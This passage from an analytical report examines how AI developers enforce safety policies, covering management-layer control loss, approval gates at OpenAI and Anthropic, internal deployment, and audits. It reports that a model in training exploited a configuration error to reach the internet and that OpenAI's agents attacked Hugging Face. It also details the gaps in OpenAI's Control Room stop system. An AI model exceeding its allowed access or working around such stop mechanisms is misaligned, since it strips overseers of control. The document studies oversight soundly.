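Engineers who took that test would have the policy's wording in front of them. In ordinary work, they are more likely to hear a rule from a manager who heard it from another manager, and either may have shortened it, softened it or forgotten part of it. Control loss is the weakening of an instruction as it passes through layers of management. Leaders usually respond by repeating the instruction, which helps with some causes of non-compliance much more than others.

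### How much survives five layers

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that companies do not keep growing indefinitely partly because bigger companies need more layers, and each layer loses some of what the top intended. If each layer passes on a share *a* of the instruction it receives, the share left after *n* layers is *a* to the power *n*. At 90 per cent per layer, only about 59 per cent is left after five layers, even though each manager passed on most of what they received.

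Small differences in how much managers pass on add up quickly. If each layer passes on 95 per cent of an instruction, 77 per cent survives five layers, but if each passes on 80 per cent, only 33 per cent does. Reports can also lose content on their way up. If each layer keeps 90 per cent in both directions, only 35 per cent of an instruction's content remains after it has gone down through five layers and come back up through them as a report.

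Removing layers helps less than the formula suggests. If each manager supervises four people, a rule needs five steps to get from the chief executive to 1,024 staff at the bottom. If each supervises ten, three steps reach 1,000, and the surviving share rises from 59 to 73 per cent. But a manager with ten people has less time to explain a rule to each of them. If the share passed on at each step falls from 90 per cent to below about 84, the company has gained nothing.

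The 90 per cent figure is an illustration, and the model is heavily simplified. It treats an instruction as a quantity that shrinks evenly, but people passing on a real instruction drop particular words. If they drop "before" from "test the model before connecting it to the internet", most of its purpose is lost, but if they drop only the explanation that came with it, the team may still do the right thing.

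The model also assumes that every layer passes on the same share. Four careful managers who pass on everything and one careless manager who passes on 59 per cent produce the same result as five managers at 90 per cent, but in the first case the company should deal with the careless manager rather than run a campaign for everyone. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone repairs or improves an instruction on the way down, as lower courts did when they declined to apply an old rule on police searches to smartphones.

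Finally, staff can read the written policy directly instead of hearing it from their managers, although nobody is there to explain it. Repeating a message through the same managers doesn't give staff this direct access, and a manager who misunderstood the rule in March will probably pass on the same misunderstanding in June.

### Why three messages reach fewer people than expected

Leaders repeat a rule to teach it to people who do not know it, to remind people who are thinking about something else, and to show that they still expect people to follow it. A message that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others. Repeating a rule does not help a team that lacks the staff or tools to comply.

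Repeating a message helps it reach more people. Suppose a rule is sent out three times, each message reaches 40 per cent of staff, and seeing one message doesn't affect the chance of seeing another. About 22 per cent of staff (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) would miss all three, so about 78 per cent would see at least one.

That assumption is rarely true of identical messages sent in the same way, because people who ignored the first email tend to ignore the second. In the extreme case, the same 40 per cent of staff read every email and the others read none, so three emails still reach 40 per cent. In a less extreme case, suppose half the staff each have a 70 per cent chance of reading any given email and the other half a 10 per cent chance. The average is still 40 per cent, but three emails reach only 62 per cent of staff. Ten emails reach 83 per cent, while the simple calculation gives over 99.

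The staff who are hardest to reach may also be the most important to reach. In the weeks before a launch, a product manager reads fewer company emails than usual and makes more decisions that the safety policy covers. A notice on the form she has to complete before launch would reach her when another email would not.

### What the phishing trials measured

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their own staff imitation phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. The practice gives researchers a record of what each of a large number of people did when faced with the same small decision at work. Such records are rare in the study of compliance.

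*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month randomised trial of more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation put each employee into one of five groups for the whole trial, which included ten phishing campaigns. In four of the groups, employees who clicked a link saw a training page. The page was either general or about the email they had just received, and either plain text or interactive, with a different combination for each group. Those in the fifth group saw only an error page.

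Training reduced clicks by only about two per hundred emails on average. The choice of email mattered far more, since some fooled 1 or 2 per cent of recipients and others more than 30 per cent. The organisation also required everyone to take a yearly security course, but Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked.

Much of the training went unseen or unread. In a typical campaign about 10 per cent of recipients clicked, so the other 90 per cent saw no training page, although over half of all employees clicked at least once during the eight months. More than half of those who got a page closed it within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter formally completed it. People who completed the interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email but, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, these people may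 have been more careful to begin with.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an earlier trial at another large company, in which training seemed to do harm. Half of the participants saw a training page if they fell for a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the half that got no training page.

A later experiment helps explain why such training sometimes works even though few people read it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested 4,554 employees of a Swiss company with three imitation phishing emails over six weeks. Some of those who entered login details on the fake website saw a training page at once. Others instead received an email the next morning telling them that they had failed and that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Some got both, and a control group got neither.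 The table covers only people who fell for at least one email.

| What happened after a failure | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email, which taught nothing about how to spot phishing, did at least as well as the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit of training comes from the periodic reminder, not the content. In their interviews, even people who had repeatedly failed said the content was neither new nor useful.

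The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than the table suggests. The warning email also went to the employee's manager and threatened a consequence, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the reminder from the effects of the threat and the manager's attention. The numbers are also small. The last column represents about ten people in the control group, one who saw only the training page and two who received only the warning.

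Timing may explain part of the difference between the Swiss and Californian results. Lain and colleagues sent their emails close together because earlier research had found that the effect of such an exercise lasts about 10 to 30 days. UC San Diego Health sent its emails roughly once a month, so many people may have stopped being careful before the next one arrived. Knowledge fades too. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people did better on security quizzes just after training but lost the gain within four or five months, and in one case within a month.

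These results suggest that an annual course on the safety policy will do little to help an engineer who makes a relevant decision seven months later. They apply best to lapses of attention, such as forgetting that fine-tuning an old model can count as a new deployment. A reminder will not persuade a team that has spent two weeks arguing that its model does not need a review, because that team hasn't forgotten the rule.

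None of these trials took place in an AI company. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own compliance listed what teams had missed but did not compare teams that had received a reminder with teams that had not, so it is not comparable evidence. A developer could easily run such a comparison by adding a notice to the deployment form for half of its product teams, chosen at random, and counting how many changes each half sent for review.

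### When people stop noticing

People pay less attention to reminders as they are repeated. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), used brain scans and eye tracking to study people who repeatedly saw computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. It fell much less when the researchers kept changing a warning's appearance.

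In a second experiment, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about what each app could access. They heeded the warnings less and less. The decline was slower for those whose warnings changed in appearance, and most of them were still heeding the warnings at the end.

A company that adds a safety notice to every internal tool will teach its staff to click past safety notices. It would do better to show a notice only when someone is about to do something the policy covers, even if that means missing a few cases. Changing the notice's appearance helps for a while, but it can't make up for the notice being irrelevant nine times out of ten.

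### Whether leaders still mean it

Staff who know a rule may still wonder whether anyone expects them to follow it, particularly if the executives who introduced it have left. US federal appeal judges face a similar doubt when the Supreme Court's membership changes. The Court reviews and reverses well under 1 per cent of their decisions, so they could often ignore an old precedent without consequence.

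Westerland, Segal and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, tested whether appeal judges follow the Supreme Court that made a precedent or the one now sitting. They randomly sampled 500 Supreme Court decisions and traced 10,198 later responses to them in the appeal courts. The judges complied in about half of these responses and departed from the precedent in 29 per cent, mostly by finding that it did not apply to the case. The rest were neutral.

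The researchers also placed each court on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the sitting Supreme Court was politically close to the justices who set the precedent, they estimated a 54 per cent chance of compliance and a 25 per cent chance of departure. When the two were far apart, the chance of compliance fell to 41 per cent and the chance of departure rose to 37 per cent. The appeal judges' own politics made no detectable difference after the researchers accounted for this gap. Crude measures of how clear the precedent was, such as the number of dissents, did not predict better compliance.

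Appeal judges therefore seem to pay attention to the people who could overrule them now, but the study cannot rule out other explanations. For instance, lawyers may bring more ambitious challenges to a precedent once they know the Court has changed.

Appeal courts were slightly more likely to follow a precedent if the Supreme Court had since treated it favourably, while unfavourable treatment had no detectable effect. The appeal court's own earlier rulings mattered more. The chance of compliance was 43 per cent when that court had made no earlier favourable rulings and 64 per cent when it had made ten. A team in a company probably also learns more from how its own last few borderline cases turned out than from another message from the chief executive.

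The Supreme Court sometimes criticises a precedent for years without overturning it. *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* (Bradley and Grove, 2025) examines samples of appeal court decisions on three such precedents. One is the *Lemon* test, a 1971 test for whether a government had unlawfully supported religion. Justices attacked it for decades, but appeal judges appointed by presidents of both parties kept applying it until 2022, when the Court announced that it had "long ago abandoned" the test and reversed an appeal court for using it.

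Something similar happened with *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Bradley and Grove note in *Disfavored Precedent as a Challenge for the Lower Federal Courts* (2026), a shorter account of their findings, that the Supreme Court last deferred to an agency on this basis in 2016. Appeal courts kept doing so regularly until about 2021, and the Supreme Court did not overturn the decision until 2024. Appeal courts may have deferred less after 2021 partly because the government's own lawyers seem to have relied on *Chevron* less often as it fell out of favour.

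The Court got a faster response when it rewrote a test. *Bivens*, the third precedent, let people sue federal officials for damages over violations of their constitutional rights. From 1983, the Court rejected one such claim after another. The share that succeeded in the appeal courts began to fall in the mid-1990s, but the law remained confused. In 2017 a majority of the justices set out a stricter test, and the numbers of cases and successful claims both dropped sharply. One appeal court had twice allowed a prisoner to sue officials for retaliating against him. When the case came back in 2020, the appeal court rejected the claim because of the new test.

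Even then, judges disagreed about how much of *Bivens* was left. In 2021 one appeals court limited it almost to the exact facts of the three cases in which the Supreme Court had allowed claims. In 2023 another let a man sue a drug enforcement agent who had allegedly punched him in a hotel lobby, although the original case concerned a search of a home.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the judges whom Westerland and colleagues counted as departing from a precedent had found only that it did not apply, and could still treat it as law. The study's result on unfavourable treatment also matches the long survival of *Lemon* and *Chevron*.

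Bradley and Grove think lower courts should respond to criticism or a narrower reading of a precedent only when it comes in a binding Supreme Court decision. In their view, lower-court judges should ignore the Court's silence, remarks by individual justices and questions at oral argument. If an AI company adopted the same principle, an executive who wanted to weaken a safety rule would have to propose an amendment to the written policy, which would give others a chance to object.

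The principle will not last if leaders fault people for following a rule that was still in force, as the Supreme Court did over *Lemon*. If a manager tells a team it should have known nobody bothers with a certain review any more, the team will start going by the manager's mood instead of the policy.

### When one order is enough

Some orders need no repetition. The political scientist Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, examined three of them in *Presidential Power* (1960). Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 and ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952, and Dwight Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock in 1957 to enforce school desegregation. People carried out all three orders promptly. Neustadt found five conditions that they had in common:

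- Nobody doubted that the president himself had given the order.
- His words were clear.
- Many people knew about the order.
- Those who received it controlled everything they needed to carry it out.
- They did not doubt that he had the right to give it.

An order from the chief executive to stop a training run can meet all five conditions. If it goes openly to the team that controls the computers, it is hard to misunderstand, and the team can act without waiting for anyone else. An instruction to "give safety proper weight" in product decisions is unclear, and a product team may not control the evaluators whose help it needs. Passing an order through five layers of management also weakens the first condition, because the team at the bottom can't tell whether the chief executive wants something or only their manager does.

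Three successful orders are not enough to show how often an order that meets the conditions fails. Neustadt also regarded command as a last resort, and the MacArthur case shows why. In December 1950 the White House ordered officials to clear public statements on foreign policy with Washington, but MacArthur kept issuing his own. Truman got prompt obedience by removing him. He could hardly have removed every general who made an unapproved statement, and a chief executive can't personally order every safety test.

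### What fits in a message to thousands

The more people a leader has to reach, the less detail each of them will take in. *You Get About Five Words*, a post by Raymond Arnold on the forum LessWrong, argues that this limit is severe. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day can exchange over four million words in a year and clear up confusions as they arise. A group of ten might all read a couple of books. A hundred people won't all read the same books, so they can coordinate around several blog posts at most, and a thousand people around one. For thousands of people, Arnold puts the limit at "about five words".

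Arnold's argument isn't based on measurement, and he warns readers that the numbers are "made up and/or sketchily sourced". A reply on the same forum, *You Get About How Many Words Exactly* (2026), objects that he never explains why the number is five, how far off it might be, or why it applies to thousands of people rather than hundreds or millions. Arnold's argument also leaves out that employers can pay people to read a document and test them on it, although the speed with which hospital staff closed their training pages suggests that many will skim it.

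The argument still helps in deciding what to repeat. "Safety is everyone's responsibility" is short enough to remember but gives an engineer nothing to do. "Fine-tuning may need safety review" is also short, and a product manager who remembers it knows when to stop and check. To find out which kinds of fine-tuning count and what the review involves, she still needs the full policy, or someone who knows it well and can answer before the launch date.

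## Approval before training, internal use and release

An approval gate is a point at which work may not continue until a named person or body agrees. A product manager close to a launch may forget that fine-tuning needs a review, or remember and hope that nobody asks. Her memory and intentions matter much less if the release system blocks her model until someone signs off. The company then depends on the people who sign off, and on how much they know.

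### The parts of a gate

Suppose a team wants to let customers fine-tune an older model. Something has to trigger a review, such as a question on the release form about whether customers will be able to change the model. The team then submits evidence, perhaps test results for a fine-tuned copy. A reviewer examines the evidence and recommends whether to approve the launch. Someone with authority over the launch makes the decision, which a more senior person or body may be able to overrule. The developer also needs a way to stop the team from launching without approval.

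A company can stop a team that lacks approval by withholding access to the model's weights, withholding the computing power needed for a large training job, or blocking the release system so that the model cannot reach customers. These controls all leave gaps. A team that already has the weights for one project needs no new permission to use them for another, a small job may fit within the computing power a team already has, and a block on releases does not stop staff from using the model internally.

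### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

The published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic cover the decision in more detail than the means of stopping work.

| Step | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new or changed deployment that might reach a danger threshold and that no existing Safeguards Report covers | A report every three to six months, plus extra analysis of significantly more capable or riskier models |
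| Evidence | A Capabilities Report, then a Safeguards Report if the model crosses a threshold | A Risk Report, with comments from staff |
| Review | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff, and usually trusted outsiders |
| Decision | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board | Can reverse a decision | Usually learns of the decision afterwards |

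OpenAI's trigger covers agents that only its own staff will use, if the agents substantially advance what AI can do. It also covers small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. Discovering an unexpected gain requires testing, so this part of the trigger works only if teams also test updates they expect to be harmless.

The Safety Advisory Group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members to renewable one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. This prevents a slow or divided group from delaying an urgent fix, but it also means the group cannot block a release the chief executive wants. The board can reverse the decision, but customers may already be using the model by then.

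The group also has to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) inside the company. But it objected that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards.

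At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and other staff review it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive both the report and these comments, so an objection can reach them even if the drafters disagree with it. The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

A Risk Report needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's own models add relatively little danger given what other developers' models already do. The extra approval makes sense because this argument is convenient for a company that wants to release a model. The chief executive and the officer can approve a model on other grounds, such as a weak argument that its safeguards work, without the board's consent.

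### The framework that OpenAI is replacing

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework with help from outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its models. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the April 2025 version is still the latest public account of who approves what.

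For Critical models, that version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework. It described safeguards for Critical capabilities in the same announcement, and may consider that enough to continue development. If so, the executives who wanted to proceed also wrote the standard that allowed them to, after they knew which model it would apply to.

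It is also unclear who now does the preparedness team's work. OpenAI denies reports that it dissolved the team in July. According to The Next Web, the company described the change as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. In May, the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. The Preparedness Framework does not assign the Capabilities Report to a named team, so a reorganisation can change who writes the most important evidence without any change to the policy.

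### What stops a research job

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that can cut off a model's output during research. As OpenAI explains in *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), a researcher's job registers with Control Room, names an approved safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough) and receives an ID. The job attaches this ID to every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before answering. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for it.

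OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the model because researchers write and frequently change the code for their own jobs. The company considered that code unsuitable for critical protections (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). This placement means researchers cannot remove the check by editing a script. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, so research stops rather than continuing unchecked. The lost research time gives the company a good reason to keep the system working.

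Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to stop a job because the software stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. The job's own code can also keep running after the model stops answering, which could matter if the model has already started a program that can run without it. An ID shows only that someone linked the job to an approved safety case, so a reviewer still has to check that the job does what the case describes.

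OpenAI had already tried a slower version of this after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused the use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, and staff then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, while others needed further changes. The company says meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delay. Because OpenAI paused all of these jobs first, teams had to show why theirs should run, and any forgotten job stayed off.

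### Who really decides

The person with the right to approve a model may have little influence over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose a project without knowing at first which projects are good and which are terrible. The boss finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise their chances by working harder. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts it if their interests overlap enough that it is better for her, on average, than doing nothing. If neither finds out, they do nothing, because a project chosen at random might be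 a disaster. The subordinate therefore makes the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose that the boss learns enough to decide 20 per cent of the time and the subordinate 90 per cent. The subordinate then decides in 72 per cent of cases, although the boss has all the formal authority. If the boss works harder and learns enough half the time, the subordinate's share falls to 45 per cent. But the subordinate now has less reason to investigate, because the boss overrules him more often. If his chance of learning enough drops to 70 per cent, he decides in 35 per cent of cases, and the share of cases in which neither knows enough to decide, originally 8 per cent, rises to 15 per cent.

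OpenAI's chief executive has formal authority over a release, but relies mostly on the Safety Advisory Group for information about the model, and the group relies mostly on the evaluation team. The evaluators therefore have real authority whenever nobody above them investigates further. The advisory group can regain some of that authority by asking for a deeper study or an independent expert's opinion. But if it does this for every model, the evaluators may put less care into their first report because they expect someone else to redo it.

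Another assumption of the model is that people don't act when they have no information. Approvers should likewise withhold approval until they have enough evidence to grant it. Once the company has announced a launch date, executives may treat a lack of bad news as permission.

### Gates that failed

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet the model's May launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said that there had been enough time to complete the tests, but that such a short schedule was not the best way to do them.

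The two sides agree that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether it affected the result. The company required approval before release, and the evaluators submitted their evidence. But a week before the launch, asking for another month of tests would have meant cancelling a launch that the whole company was expecting.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that was supposed to approve releases of the most capable models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval, apparently using GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft at first denied using OpenAI's models in the tests, but later acknowledged that some had used GPT-4 before the board approved it. The board depended on Microsoft to submit its plans, and OpenAI seems to have had nothing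 in place to prevent Microsoft from running a model it already had.

The third case involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which follows written instructions that staff can change without retraining the model. In February 2025 users found that these included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI called this an unauthorised modification that broke its policies and said someone had got around its review process for such changes.

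xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and to add checks so that employees could not change them without review. The promise implies that one person had been able to make the change alone, whatever the review process required. Outsiders have only xAI's word that the changes were unauthorised, and a company has an obvious reason to blame an individual for an embarrassing result. The cases concerned political bias rather than catastrophic risk, but a person who can change a model's instructions alone could also remove a safety instruction.

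### Why a second gate may add little

After a failure like these, a company may well add another approval. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of those problems get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if both rely on the same report and miss whatever it leaves out, they miss the same problems, and the company still misses 20 per cent.

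Most cases fall in between. Suppose the report leaves out 15 per cent of serious problems, and each reviewer independently overlooks about 6 per cent of the problems it includes. Each reviewer alone then misses about 20 per cent of all serious problems, and the two together miss 15.3 per cent. A third reviewer reading the same report reduces this only to about 15.0 per cent. If the second reviewer instead runs separate tests and still misses 20 per cent, but independently of the report, the two together miss 4 per cent.

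Extra reviewers can also make one another careless. If a careful reviewer working alone misses 20 per cent of problems, but each of two reviewers misses 45 per cent because they expect the other to catch mistakes, the two together miss just over 20 per cent, even when their mistakes are independent. The company would have done slightly better, and finished sooner, with one careful reviewer.

OpenAI's advisory group, leadership and board committee provide less protection than three independent checks would, because they all start from the same reports. A director may still object to a risk that an executive would accept, but none of the three groups is likely to notice that the evaluators left out a test.

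Outside reviewers help most when they have their own evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer receives the Risk Report with few or no redactions and comments on it publicly within 30 days. The company also expects to answer some follow-up questions. A good reviewer could find errors in the report's reasoning, but would have more trouble finding facts that the company did not know or left out. The review does not have to finish before the decision, although Anthropic wants to work towards completing it before the board and the Trust consider the report.

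The four organisations that OpenAI chose as assessors in November 2026 can get closer to the original evidence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive whatever each assessment needs from a list that includes saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). This access could reveal a problem that OpenAI's own report leaves out, if the problem is within the scope of an assessment. The assessors investigate and report, but OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release the model.

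### Models that only staff use

Requiring approval only before public release is too late for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Staff may use a model for months before customers do, and some models never go on sale. OpenAI employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Such a model could leak secrets or damage the company's own safety work without reaching a customer. Anthropic is particularly concerned that a model in wide use inside an AI company could influence the training of its successors and manipulate the evidence about their safety.

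OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers internal use unevenly. A model with High capability in biology must have safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A model with High cyber capability must also have safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale" internal deployment, so someone has to decide how many users or agents count as large-scale. For models that greatly speed up AI research, the framework's main list requires only security controls at the High level, although another part mentions a report on misalignment as a possible further step. Internal use matters most for this capability because the company's own researchers would be the main users.

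The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Anthropic's policy sets a 30-day limit for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model, but the 30 days start only when the company determines that the model poses the greater risk, so staff can have used the model for weeks before the analysis comes out. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must also assess whether its earlier decisions to deploy such models internally still look reasonable.

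*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) proposed two bodies to fill this gap. An internal deployment team would do the technical work of applying the company's rules on who may use a model and for what, and of watching for breaches. An internal deployment oversight board, with a broader membership, would supervise the team and the decisions to deploy. This division is sensible, because a board that meets once a month cannot check each request for access, and a technical team may find it hard to refuse the head of research if it reports to him. The board would still get most of its information from the team, so it could have little real influence despite its formal authority.

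OpenAI has since added safety reviews before release. Under the process it described in November 2026, a model needs one review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before public release. OpenAI may take these decisions to the Safety Advisory Group but does not have to. Someone therefore has to judge which decisions are serious enough for the group, and an executive who expects the group to object has a reason not to consult it.

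Evaluators cannot find out what a model can do without running it, so the first approval for internal use has to rest on forecasts and on results from earlier models. The company can start by letting a few people run the model in a sealed environment, then add users and tools as the evidence improves. Each step needs its own approval, or a small test can gradually turn into general use without anyone deciding that it should.

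Training can also be dangerous, since a model can act while it is still learning. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework for this, and said that full safety cases with the rigor of those in aviation were an aspiration. Eight days before the paper came out, a model in training had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, which showed why approval at the start of a run is not enough. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

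### Who can stop the chief executive

The chief executive has the final or joint decision in both companies' procedures. A chief executive may also want to use a model without releasing it, which a requirement for approval before release would not cover. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls on internal use that bind even the chief executive. It argues that a developer with such models should be able to show that even employees with the highest level of access could not use them to do much more catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions or monitoring as well as an internal usage policy.

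Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation unilaterally. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. Logs could help detect an executive's misuse of a model, but they would not necessarily prevent it. Their value also depends on who reads them, and they would achieve very little if the security team could report suspicious behaviour by the chief executive only to the chief executive.

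A technical control has a similar weakness. Suppose a model will not run without approval from two people. If both report to the chief executive, she can order them to approve her request or replace them with people who will. The control is stronger if one approver answers to the board and can be dismissed only by the board. It is stronger still if the system automatically alerts the board whenever someone changes the list of approvers, because the chief executive could otherwise ask an engineer to add someone more cooperative.

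Even a board's power over a chief executive can be mostly formal. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days.

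## How violations are found: audits, monitoring and staff reports

Approval gates cover only the work that teams submit. If a team skips a gate, or changes the model after passing it, the company has to find out some other way.

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress learns that a government agency is breaking the rules. In "police patrols", Congress inspects a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to prefer fire alarms. Patrols spend legislators' time on conduct nobody objects to, and still miss most violations because they cover only a sample. Complaints point to violations that have hurt somebody, and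 the people who complain do much of the work of finding them.

An AI company can't rely as much on outside complaints, because most breaches of a safety policy hurt nobody at the time. A customer can't tell that evaluators skipped a test. When an outsider does report a breach, it may be too late, as when Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had been attacked by OpenAI's own agents. Employees are best placed to notice a breach early, but their careers depend on the managers they would be complaining about.

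Inspectors can find violations without anyone reporting them, but they see mainly what teams have recorded. A team that tested a model half-heartedly may leave much the same paperwork as one that tried hard, but a colleague working alongside them would know the difference.

### Choosing what to inspect

Inspectors can improve their chances of finding violations by considering who made a decision and what that person wanted. Charles Cameron, Jeffrey Segal and Donald Songer modelled this in *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (2000), which examines how the US Supreme Court chooses which lower-court decisions to review. In their model, the Supreme Court sees the lower court's ruling, its politics and some of the facts of the case, but the lower court knows the facts better and can exploit that.

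In the model, a conservative Supreme Court never reviews a conservative ruling, because even a liberal lower court would reach one only when the facts left it little choice. The Supreme Court reviews some liberal rulings, more often when the visible facts make the result look doubtful or when the lower court is especially liberal. Cameron and colleagues tested these predictions on search-and-seizure cases from 1972 to 1986.

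By the same logic, a company should spend little time checking a product team that reports its own model as too dangerous to launch. It should look much harder at a team whose model scored just below the threshold and is due to launch next week. Unlike the Supreme Court, which learns of cases from the losing side, a company's inspectors have to find violations on their own.

Random checks can miss violations, especially rare ones. Suppose that 2 per cent of a company's training and test runs break a rule. An inspector who checks 50 runs at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). She would need to check 149 to raise that to 95 per cent. If only one run in 1,000 breaks the rule, 50 checks give her about a 5 per cent chance, and she would need nearly 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. These figures hold only if she recognises every violation she looks at. If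 she recognises half of them, her chance with 50 checks at the 2 per cent rate falls from 64 to just under 40 per cent.

Finding no violations in a sample is also weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. If an inspector checks 50 runs and finds none that break the rule, the violation rate across all runs could still be nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Targeting helps if violations cluster. Suppose the company has 5,000 runs and 100 violations, and one team with 500 runs committed 80 of them. An inspector who checks 25 runs from that team and 25 from everyone else has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of that team's violations, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding any of the other 20. If she stopped checking the other teams, they would soon realize it.

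Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes a check in which staff examined a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training, to see whether they matched the company's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent re-run again flagged nothing. Dropping a check that duplicates others is reasonable, but Anthropic gives no sample size, so outsiders can't tell how rare a problem the check would have found.

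### Three lines of defence

Many large organisations divide checking among three groups, which auditors call the three lines of defence. The first line is the teams that do the work, who are responsible for following the rules. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who help interpret the rules and monitor how well teams follow them, but answer to management. The third line is internal audit, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks.

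For example, when a product team lets customers fine-tune an older model, it should notice that the change may need a new assessment. Compliance staff should already have put a question about this on the release form, and should compare the forms with the list of models that customers can actually fine-tune. Internal auditors should check whether compliance staff make that comparison, and tell the board if they don't.

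AI companies have the first two lines in some form but don't always separate them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does second-line work but also takes part in the decisions that a compliance officer would normally check. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a second line because it only makes recommendations.

### What internal auditors would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the subjects that the third line might audit into three layers.

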